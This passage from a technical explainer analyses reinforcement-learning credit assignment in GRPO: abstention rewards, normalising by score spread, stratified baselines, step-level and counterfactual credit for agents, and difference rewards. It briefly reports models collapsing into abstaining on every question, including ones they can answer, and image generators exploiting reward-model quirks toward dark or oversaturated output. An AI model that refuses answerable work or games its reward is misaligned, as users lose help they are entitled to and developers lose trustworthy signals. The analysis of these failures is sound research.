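Whether a failed attempt should get credit for outscoring other failures depends on what the scores measure. A program that passes nine of ten tests is probably closer to working than one that passes none, and crediting it provides a training signal when no attempt succeeds. Even in Garg and colleagues' task, a score of −1 instead of −2 marks a less confident mistake, which is arguably an improvement. If the difference between two failing scores reflects only the quirks of an AI judge, crediting the higher one is a mistake. Changing the baseline does not fix this on average, so the developer has to give all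 failures the same score.

### Saying "I don't know"

The group also determines whether training encourages a model to admit ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. In a group of one abstention and three wrong answers, the mean is −0.75, so the abstention gets a credit of +0.75. If the other three answers are correct instead, the mean is +0.75 and the abstention gets −0.75. A developer would want this, because the other answers indicate whether the model knew enough to answer.

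If abstentions and wrong answers both receive −1, a group containing only these two gives no training signal. Abstaining then gets negative credit whenever the group includes a correct answer and never gets positive credit, so the model learns not to abstain. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *TIAR* that with the three-level reward, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of a correct answer is below 50%.

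In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on factual questions with this three-level reward. On the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly before training. After training, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 24.0%. Training with a two-level reward instead produced more correct answers (60.3%) but also more incorrect ones (39.5%). On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-level reward abstained 84.5% of the time.

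They also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions and gave wrong answers to 26.9%. With a reward of +0.5, it abstained on 33.7% and gave wrong answers to 15.8%. A reward of 0 produced the best truthfulness score, which is unsurprising because that score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so abstentions also count as 0.

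*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for the same three-level reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The last row for each model shows their own method, also called KARL.

| Model | Training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| | Two-level reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| | Three-level reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
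| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| | Two-level reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| | Three-level reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

Part of this loss of correct answers follows from the reward. On a question that a model gets right 40% of the time, answering earns −0.2 on average, so abstaining is the better choice. But in training runs with a batch size of 64, the smallest that Gao and colleagues tried, the model soon abstained on every question. Every group then contained only abstentions, so learning stopped. They attribute this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions always got positive credit in these groups, which early in training outnumbered the other groups that affect abstention.

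This does not fully explain why a model would stop answering questions it knows, since abstaining gets negative credit on those questions. Che and colleagues attribute it to the network sharing one tendency to abstain across questions. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 5% of the time on the other half. Answering is worth +0.8 on the first half and −0.9 on the second, or −0.05 on average. If a single adjustable number controlled how often the policy answers, training would push it toward abstaining on all questions. Che and colleagues prove that this collapse would not happen if each question had its own number.

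They tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a reward that penalized wrong answers, on a mix of questions where answering everything lost points on average. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. A biased group mean could not have caused the drop, because they used the leave-one-out baseline. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward-based credit from the questions with low accuracy, and the median probability stayed at 1.000.

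The usual penalty for departing from the original model did not prevent the collapse, because its effect weakens along with the reward signal as answers become rare. In a single run, a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps, but it began to answer again after more than 6,000 steps.

Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided the collapse because answering earned a positive reward on average on their training questions. The figures for CRAG with retrieval fit this, since the untrained Llama model already gave more correct answers than wrong ones.

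KARL tries to avoid the trap by basing the reward for abstaining on the other answers in the group. An abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any answer in the group is correct, and +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half of the data instead uses a two-level reward that gives no credit for abstaining. When Gao and colleagues used that reward for all of the first-stage data, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage then had no abstentions to reward, and the abstention rate stayed at zero.

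The method needs groups large enough to show whether the model can answer a question. A policy that gets a question right 20% of the time produces no correct answer in 41% of groups of four, but in only 17% of groups of eight. With groups of four, KARL's accuracy with Llama was 32.2% instead of 42.7%, and the model abstained on 56.8% of questions instead of 40.6%.

Pan and colleagues also adjust the value of abstaining to the difficulty of the question. They first raised the abstention reward on questions where most attempts failed. This also raised the group mean, so correct answers got less credit, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points compared with the fixed three-level reward. They therefore leave the rewards unchanged and add the adjustment to the abstention's advantage after subtracting the mean. Without the division by the standard deviation, the two versions differ only by a shift in the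 baseline, which is nearly neutral on average. The comparison is weak evidence that the shared mean caused the loss, because it rests on single training runs.

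## Dividing by the spread of scores

In its original form, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This never changes an advantage's sign, so within one group it acts only like a higher or lower learning rate. But the standard deviation differs between groups, so dividing by it changes how much each group counts in training. Averaging over more samples does not remove this effect.

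### Hard and easy prompts

Suppose rewards are 1 or 0 and a fraction p of the answers in a group are correct. The mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a correct answer gets

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

and a wrong answer gets −√(p / (1 − p)). The table shows groups of eight.

| Correct answers | Credit for a correct answer, undivided | Same, divided | Size of the group's update, undivided | Same, divided |
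|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.875 | +2.65 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 | +0.38 | 0.109 | 0.331 |

The last two columns use a result from Bay and Yearick (2026). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that with pass/fail rewards, a group's update always points from its wrong answers toward its correct ones. (Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO without the division, and DAPO uses dynamic sampling.) The update's length is proportional to the standard deviation with the division, and to its square without. Either way, this factor is largest for an evenly split group. For a group with one correct answer, it is 66% as large as for an even split with the division, and 44% as large without it.

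Dividing by the spread of scores changes the objective. With large groups, training maximizes the average success rate without the division and the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) with it, where p is the success rate on a prompt. That function is steep near 0 and 1, so a one-point gain in success rate counts 2.3 times as much at 5% or 95% as at 50%. Suppose a change to the network would raise success on one prompt from 5% to 6% and lower it on another from 50% to 48.5%. Average success would fall, but the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) would rise, so training would favor the change only with the division. Both objectives have the same best policy if the network can solve every prompt, but their best policies can differ if doing better on one prompt means doing worse on another.

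To estimate the size of the shift, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 24.7% of the total update with the division, up from 13.9% without it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, their share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because most groups on such problems contain no signal.

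Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this reweighting a "question-level difficulty bias" and dropped the division. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), also drops a division by the length of each answer, which weakens the per-token penalty on long wrong answers. With an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO at similar accuracy. But the experiment removed both divisions at once, and the shorter answers probably come from removing the length division, so the result is little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

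Extra weight on hard prompts may be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each simulated prompt had its own adjustable number, so improving on one prompt could not make another worse. Some of the gain may also come from larger steps, because the standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

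*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* found that, in real training with groups of eight, dividing by the spread multiplied advantages by an average of 2.84 on prompts where the model improved slowly and 2.43 on easy ones. The division therefore can't explain the slow progress, since it boosted the slow prompts slightly more.

### Why developers normalize

Dividing by the spread of scores keeps advantages in the same range, which makes training insensitive to the units of the reward. Without the division, switching from a reward model that scores answers from 0 to 1 to one that scores them from 0 to 100 would make advantages about 100 times larger, and a learning rate that used to work might damage the policy.

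Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, also give a theoretical argument for the division. They interpret it as adapting the step size to each prompt, and prove that under mild conditions training converges faster with it than without it. With 7-billion-parameter models, though, they could not statistically distinguish the normalization schemes they compared. They consider this consistent with their theory, which predicts gains only when prompts differ enough.

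A developer can solve the problem of units without a separate factor for each prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning methods typically normalize over a whole batch, which gives every prompt in the batch the same factor. In a team of agents, a developer can also normalize each agent's rewards separately.

### Small gaps between scores

Insensitivity to units has a cost, because the division also erases the difference between a large gap and a tiny one.

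| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.801, 0.800, 0.799, 0.800 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00071 | 0.071 |
| Best answer's advantage, undivided | +0.001 | +0.1 |
| Best answer's advantage, divided | +1.41 | +1.41 |

If the reward model's scores are only reliable to about 0.01, the order of the first group is mostly noise, yet it influences training as much as the order of the second. Pass/fail rewards limit the problem, because in a group of eight with at least one correct and one wrong answer, dividing by the spread multiplies advantages by 2 to 3.02. With graded scores, the factor can be in the thousands.

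Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute a failure in training image generators to this effect. They trained the model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, in groups of eight images per prompt, using reward models that score one image at a time. Such models often give nearly identical scores to similar images, and the division turns these small gaps into what they call an "illusory advantage". With the reward model UnifiedReward, scores kept rising while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. With another, HPSv2, the images became badly oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. HPSv2's scores varied less within groups than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation, but two reward models are a small sample.

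Training reinforced the wrong behavior here because the dark images earned higher scores. The division can't be the original source of the error, since undivided advantages also favor dark images if the reward model slightly prefers them. But the division changes how strongly this preference counts compared with real differences on other prompts and with the usual penalty for departing from the original model. Divided advantages stay large when scores bunch together, whereas undivided advantages shrink, so the penalty can keep the policy from changing much.

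Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The reward therefore depends on the other images. To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new model, they also computed win rates from UnifiedReward's scores, counting the image with the higher score as the winner. The table shows results on two benchmarks that test whether images match their prompts. Wang and colleagues created the first benchmark.

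| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

With the reward model fixed, switching to win rates greatly reduced the drift toward dark images. But the switch accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench, so most of the gain came from the pairwise model.

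The reason win rates help is less clear. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread rewards over a wider range, so the division no longer magnifies trivial gaps. But win rates also ignore the size of a gap. If the comparisons give a consistent ranking of eight images, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Their standard deviation is then always 0.33, so the division only scales rewards by a constant. The best image gets +1.53 whether it is far better than the others or almost identical to them.

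Another possible explanation is that win rates limit the credit for extreme scores. When scores are divided by their spread, an image far ahead of seven equal ones gets +2.65, so a cue that the reward model greatly overvalues gets more credit than it does with win rates. A run with UnifiedReward's scores and no division would test the original explanation more directly than any of these comparisons.

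### Overconfident forecasts

On a math problem, the correct answer is fixed, so dividing by the spread of scores mainly affects how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. When the outcome is uncertain, the division can also change which answer training favors on a single prompt.

Suppose a model forecasts the probability of an event, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This reward is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasting the true probability earns the most on average. Now suppose the event happens 70% of the time, and a group of forecasts, half at 70% and half at 80%, is scored against the same outcome. The table shows the credit for the 80% forecast.

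| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | +0.067 | −0.203 | −0.014 |
| Divided | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the 80% forecast loses more when the event doesn't happen than it gains when it does, so training correctly favors 70%. The division makes the gain and the loss equal, so training instead favors the forecast that scores better more often, which is the 80% forecast, 70% of the time. By the same reasoning, training favors 90% over 80%, and the policy's forecasts keep moving toward certainty.

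Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive the general version. For large groups, the average credit for a forecast is approximately

p · (r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r₀ − μ₀) / σ₀

Here p is the true probability of the event. If the event happens, the forecast's reward is r₁, and the group's rewards have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. If it does not, the corresponding values are r₀, μ₀ and σ₀. As forecasts concentrate above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the gain. This makes the policy more confident, which widens the gap further. Without the division, the average credit is correct apart from a harmless constant factor from the group mean.

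The first test used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The policy chose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category. With the division, it ended up forecasting 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above. The second test used Qwen3-4B, trained on results from a real CRISPR experiment to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies.

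| Training method | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| Learned value function | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Removing the division nearly eliminated the error in both experiments. Accuracy hardly changed, because it only measures whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%. A developer who tracks accuracy alone would therefore miss the problem. The CRISPR figure for GRPO may overstate the error a careful developer would see, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all methods at the same late point in training, although GRPO's reward on validation data had started to fall early.

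The overconfidence comes from wrong updates, not misgeneralization. In the synthetic experiment, the policy was overconfident about the categories it had trained on, and the cause is visible in the advantages. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports the related result that removing the division raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for faithfully expressing its uncertainty by 0.06 on average.

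When there are more than two outcomes, the distortion can make forecasts either overconfident or too cautious. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ALPHABET* that, for large groups, dividing by the spread of scores makes training aim at altered probabilities. Each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the target becomes about 77%, 19% and 4%, which is overconfident. If they are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it becomes about 44%, 33% and 22%, which is too cautious. The target matches the true probabilities only if the standard deviations are equal. It also changes during training, because the standard deviations depend on the policy's current forecasts.

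In their experiments, the division again made the model overconfident. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search dated news articles and forecast real events, with and without the division. They measured the Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the probabilities, so lower is better. When the reward was logarithmic, the model scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. When the reward was the Brier score itself, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. The model's top choice was about equally accurate with or without the division.

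The runs with the logarithmic reward give a cleaner comparison than those with the Brier reward. In the Brier runs, the model trained with the division gave 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the other model, and each counted as the worst possible score of 2. Among usable forecasts, the two models averaged about 0.71 and 0.67 respectively, so roughly half of the gap between their overall averages comes from unusable forecasts rather than poor probabilities.

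## Deciding which attempts count as peers

GRPO compares an attempt with every other attempt at the same prompt, even if the approaches differ. A search agent, for example, may answer from memory in one attempt and send four queries to a search engine before answering in another. A developer could compare each attempt only with those that used a similar approach, but this can remove the credit for choosing a better approach.

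### Attempts with the same number of searches

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, call the usual comparison "apples-to-oranges". They divide the attempts at a question into strata by the number of searches and judge each attempt against the mean of its own stratum. GRPO's undivided advantage is the sum of two gaps:

reward − group mean = (reward − stratum mean) + (stratum mean − group mean)

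The gap between the stratum mean and the group mean is the same for every attempt in a stratum. Zhu and colleagues call this gap "cross-stratum bias", remove it, and divide what remains by the stratum's standard deviation.

They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool, with eight attempts per question. Their final method blends the stratified advantage with GRPO's. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

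| Model | GRPO | Strata only | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.3% | 36.7% | 41.6% |
| Instruction-tuned | 29.2% | 39.9% | 40.5% |

The base model settled at about one search per question with GRPO and reached about 2.5 with the blend. The gains came mainly on questions that require combining several facts. On one such benchmark, Bamboogle, the base model's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 42.7%, while on the simpler Natural Questions it rose only from 45.2% to 45.9%.

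The largest average gain, 11.3 points, is for the instruction-tuned model, whose GRPO training collapsed. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with plain GRPO on the same questions and search corpus, and it averaged 37.4% on the same benchmarks. They trained for 400 steps instead of 200, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the 11.3-point gain probably reflects a failed baseline run.

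### Whether the shared mean is biased

A baseline is usually called biased if it changes the direction of the average update. The neutrality proof shows that the group mean does not, so the gap that Zhu and colleagues remove is part of the correct gradient.

Let p_k be the probability that an attempt falls in stratum k, and μ_k the mean reward there. The expected reward is the sum of p_k · μ_k over all strata, and the product rule gives

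gradient = Σ p_k · ∇μ_k + Σ μ_k · ∇p_k

The terms with ∇μ_k improve the answers within each stratum, for example by teaching the policy to write better queries. The terms with ∇p_k make the policy more likely to use the numbers of searches that work better. Comparing attempts only within strata keeps the ∇μ_k terms and drops the ∇p_k terms. *Stratified GRPO* states in its proof that "the structural part of the gradient is eliminated". The paper calls the method unbiased because the advantages average zero in each stratum, but the updates do not follow the gradient of the expected reward.

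Suppose attempts without a search earn 0.2 on average and attempts with a search earn 0.6. A group of ten, with five attempts of each kind, might turn out as follows.

| Attempt | Number | Credit against the group mean (0.4) | Credit against the stratum mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, correct | 1 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No search, wrong | 4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Search, correct | 3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Search, wrong | 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
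| All attempts without a search | 5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| All attempts with a search | 5 | +1.0 | 0 |

With the group mean, the five searching attempts get a total credit of +1.0, so the policy learns to search more. With the stratum means, each stratum's total is zero, so the choice to search gets no credit even though it triples the success rate. Dividing by each stratum's standard deviation doesn't help, because the totals remain zero. Comparing attempts only within their stratum has the same flaw as judging padded answers only against other padded answers.

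Zhu and colleagues also prove that stratification lowers the variance of the advantages. In the example, the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.20, but the 0.04 removed comes entirely from the difference between searching and not searching, which the policy needs to learn from.

Comparing attempts within strata loses no learning signal when the policy can't influence the feature that defines the strata. If the search engine happens to be down for half of the attempts, ∇p_k is zero, and comparing attempts made under the same conditions only reduces noise.

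### Why stratification can still help

The correct gradient favors the choice that is better for the current policy, and an untrained policy may be bad at searching. Suppose searching yields a mean reward of 0.1 and answering from memory yields 0.2, but with practice searching could yield 0.6. GRPO then lowers the probability of searching, a form of early commitment that leaves the policy fewer attempts from which to learn to search well. Comparing attempts within strata removes the pressure against searching, so the policy continues to practice.

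Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, observed conditions that could cause this. They trained models that could choose whether to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. Under GRPO, only 20–35% of attempts used a tool. For about 40% of the questions where the model tried tools, all of its tool-using attempts were wrong. The attempts without tools were all wrong for about 25% of questions. Group size may explain some of this difference, because there were usually fewer attempts with tools, and a small group is more likely to be all wrong than a large one.

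Their remedy keeps the shared comparison. When all tool-using attempts at a question fail, the method takes the reasoning that led up to a failed tool call and samples new calls from there. It compares the new attempts with one another and credits the reasoning if any of them succeeds. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.8 points over GRPO. A developer can therefore give the policy more practice with tools without removing the credit for choosing to use them.

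GRPO doesn't always discourage repeated searching. *EG-GRPO* (2026) reports a sharp fall in tool calls during plain GRPO training. But in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained this way averaged 1.7 to 2.1 searches per question across five settings with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

### What the blend restores

The final version of Stratified GRPO computes

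advantage = α · (stratified advantage) + (1 − α) · (GRPO advantage)

with α = 0.8 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.6 for the base model. This restores the credit for choosing how often to search, at 20% or 40% of its strength in GRPO. In the example, the searching attempts have an average advantage of +0.41 under GRPO, after the division by the standard deviation, and zero within strata. The blend gives them +0.08 or +0.16.

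Zhu and colleagues instead introduce the blend because the mean of a small stratum is noisy. In the extreme case, a stratum contains a single attempt, whose advantage is always zero. Suppose seven attempts answer wrongly without searching, and the eighth searches three times and finds the answer. Within strata, all eight advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from the successful attempt. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, and the blend with α = 0.8 gives it +0.53.

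Blending added 4.9 points to the base model's average accuracy but only 0.6 to the instruction-tuned model's. The experiment does not show how much of these gains came from lower noise and how much from the restored credit.

### A coefficient for the gap between strategies

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, control the gap between group means with a single number, λ. They call the difference between a subgroup's mean and the whole group's mean the subgroup offset, and use the baseline

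b = group mean + λ · (subgroup mean − group mean)

At λ = 1, each attempt is compared only with its subgroup, and at λ = 0 the baseline is the usual group mean. A negative λ lowers the baseline for the better subgroups, so they get extra credit. In the search example, the average credit for a searching attempt is zero at λ = 1, +0.14 at 0.3, +0.2 at 0, and +0.26 at −0.3.

They tested this on competition math, with subgroups defined by solution strategy. The model proposed several strategies for each problem, and the researchers selected four and sampled eight attempts with each strategy in the prompt. They compared λ = 0.3 ("Alignment") and λ = −0.3 ("Contrast") with an anchor that used the same strategies but λ = 0. The table shows averages over four benchmarks. "Solved in 16" is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

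| Method | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: solved in 16 | Olmo3-7B: accuracy | Olmo3-7B: solved in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, no strategies | 23.5% | 52.0% | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Anchor (λ = 0) | 22.3% | 50.0% | 29.0% | 55.3% |
| Alignment (λ = 0.3) | 22.9% | 51.2% | 28.8% | 56.7% |
| Contrast (λ = −0.3) | 23.3% | 53.7% | 29.2% | 57.9% |

Alignment and Contrast both modestly beat the anchor, except that Alignment slightly lowers Olmo's accuracy. But Alignment does worse than plain GRPO in every reported comparison. Contrast solves slightly more problems than GRPO in 16 attempts but has lower accuracy, by 2 points on Olmo. Zhou and colleagues attribute the anchor's deficit to the model seeing strategies in its prompts during training but not during testing.

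The policy does not choose its strategy during training, so these results are a poor test of whether to credit the choice of a better one. Each selected strategy gets exactly eight attempts, and the updates only change how the model answers once the strategy is in its prompt. The offset therefore depends only on the prompt and on other attempts, apart from a small contribution from the answer's own reward. The neutrality proof implies that the offset should hardly change the average direction of the updates, although it can still affect their noise and how they interact with clipping.

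The small gains fit this explanation. In tests on Qwen with λ at ±0.5 and ±0.7, neither direction clearly beat the anchor on problems solved in 16 attempts. When the researchers assigned each offset to the wrong strategy, both directions fell below the anchor on all four benchmarks. They acknowledge this result might only show that a badly calibrated baseline does harm.

### Attempts from the same state

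The number of searches results from the agent's decisions, so comparing attempts with the same number hides the effect of those decisions. Better peers are attempts that share the same history up to a decision and differ in what the agent did next.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GiGPO. It samples full attempts as GRPO does, then looks for states that occur more than once, such as the same page of a shopping site. It groups the agent's actions from each such state and compares the rewards that followed, discounted for delay, to give each action a step-level advantage. It adds this to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. If one attempt searches and another answers immediately from the same state, the difference in their results affects the credit given to searching.

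In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a page of search results clicks the wrong item, goes back, then clicks the right one and succeeds. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" and fails. Suppose success is worth 1, comes one step after the right click, and loses 10% of its value with each step of delay. The right click then has a return of 0.9, the wrong click 0.729, and "next page" 0. Their mean is 0.543, so the undivided step-level advantages are +0.357, +0.186 and −0.543. The wrong click ranks below the right one but still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

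The table shows success rates for GRPO and the version of GiGPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text simulator, and WebShop is a simulated shopping site.

| Model | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: GiGPO | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8% | 86.1% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 90.2% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

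Removing either the comparison of whole attempts or the comparison of steps substantially lowered success, so the two provide different information.

GiGPO differs from GRPO only when states recur, as more than 65% did in ALFWorld. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *KnowGPO* that agents searching the open web rarely reach the same state twice, even when they have found the same facts. Their method therefore groups steps at which the agent has found the same subset of the facts needed for the answer. On the GAIA benchmark, it scored 40.2%, while GRPO and GiGPO both scored 35.0%. But it also rewards each newly found fact, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping.

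The results for GiGPO on question answering are mixed. In the five settings that Zhao and colleagues tested, plain outcome rewards gave the best average accuracy in three and GiGPO in one. They also found that the widely used 2018 Wikipedia corpus, on which Zhu and colleagues trained their agents, lacked the evidence needed to answer 3,321 of 9,000 training questions. Training on a completed corpus raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, which was larger than the differences between training methods.

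Two agents can also reach the same page with different information in memory. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this distorts GiGPO's estimates of how good an action was. Requiring identical histories would avoid the distortion, but such matches are rare, so the groups would be small and their means noisy. The paper's method averages over several groupings and gives more weight to those with longer shared histories. Since the history comes before the action, ignoring it should mostly add noise rather than change which action training favors on average.

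### Attempts with the same luck

Two attempts from the same state can still end differently by chance. For example, a good query may lead to failure because the agent later misreads a passage. Surio and colleagues separate the effect of a decision from such accidents by rerunning an attempt with one decision changed and the later randomness held fixed.

A language model can sample a token by adding random noise to each token's logit and picking the highest total. One credit-assignment method stores this noise for every position in an attempt. To judge the decision made at a given turn, it samples an alternative from the same policy with fresh noise, then continues the attempt from there with the original noise for all later turns. The credit for the original decision is the original result minus the alternative's result. This difference measures how much better the decision was than another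 one the policy might have made. It does not measure other effects, such as that of removing an agent from a team.

Suppose one query leads to success 55% of the time and an alternative 45% of the time. If the randomness in the two continuations is independent, the better query wins in 30.25% of pairs and loses in 20.25%. If the continuations share the same randomness perfectly, it could win in 10% of pairs and never lose. The average credit is +0.1 in both cases, but its variance falls from 0.495 to 0.09. In practice, the continuations diverge because different queries return different text. In the experiments, sharing the randomness reduced the squared error of the credit to about 43% of its value with independent randomness.

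Surio and colleagues checked the credit against the true advantage of 1,036 decisions, which they estimated from 128 reruns each. Among decisions that mattered, the credit had the wrong sign 31.8% of the time with GRPO, 21.7% with a comparison to an independent rerun, and 6.9% with twin credit. Part of this improvement comes from ties, which give a decision no credit in either direction. In training, 71% of twin pairs tied, compared with 48% of independent pairs. Among pairs that didn't tie, the sign was right about 76% of the time for twins and 58% for independent reruns.

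| Training method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Generated tokens relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 1.0 |
| GRPO with twice as many attempts | 38.1% | 2.0 |
| GiGPO | 39.3% | 1.0 |
| Independent reruns | 41.2% | about 1.7 |
| Twin credit | 42.7% | 1.7 |

Most of the gain over GRPO therefore came from comparing decisions made in the same state, and sharing randomness between attempts added another 1.5 points. The method requires tools that give the same response when the agent repeats a call. A fixed collection of documents meets this requirement, but live web search meets it only if the developer stores the results. When the researchers randomly replaced 30% of retrieved passages, twin credit still beat independent reruns by 1.7 points.

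Twin credit can also teach an agent when to stop searching. In another experiment, Surio and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each search the agent made. Twins that answered earlier showed which searches had been unnecessary. The average number of searches per question fell from 2.41 to 1.92, while the score on HotpotQA, including the search penalty, rose from 34.9 to 44.3.

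## Crediting an agent for the difference it makes

Agents working as a team often all receive the same reward. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a simulator in which eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a spreading fire. If the fire stays small, a shared reward credits the crew that cut the decisive firebreak, a crew that wetted ground a teammate had already wetted, and an aircraft that did nothing. These errors average out over many episodes, but this takes longer with more agents. A designer can instead credit each agent by comparing the team's result with what it would have been without that agent's action.

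### The difference reward

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, named this comparison the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man finds out what his town would be like if he had never lived. Later work calls it the difference reward:

D_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i)

Here G is the team's result, a_i is agent i's action, a_−i is the other agents' actions, and c_i is the default action.

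Suppose agent i switches from action a to action a′ while the others' actions stay the same. Its difference reward changes by

[G(a′, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i)] − [G(a, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i)] = G(a′, a_−i) − G(a, a_−i)

The default terms cancel because they don't depend on what agent i does. When the agent switches actions, its reward therefore changes by the same amount as the team's result.

In policy-gradient training, the default term is a baseline. If the agents choose their actions independently, given what each has observed, the neutrality proof applies, so the average update is the same as with the shared team reward and only the noise changes. Suppose the team's result is the sum of 100 agents' contributions, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The result has a standard deviation of 5, although no agent can change it by more than 1. With a default contribution of 0, each agent's difference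 reward is just its own contribution, so the other 99 agents add no noise. If contributions interact, some noise from the other agents remains.

### The bar problem

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on 168 agents that each choose one night of the week to go to a bar. A night with x guests is worth x · e^(−x/6) to the team, which peaks at 2.21 with six guests and falls toward zero as the bar gets more crowded. The team does best when six agents go on each of six nights and the other 132 go on the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing. The default action is not to go on any night.

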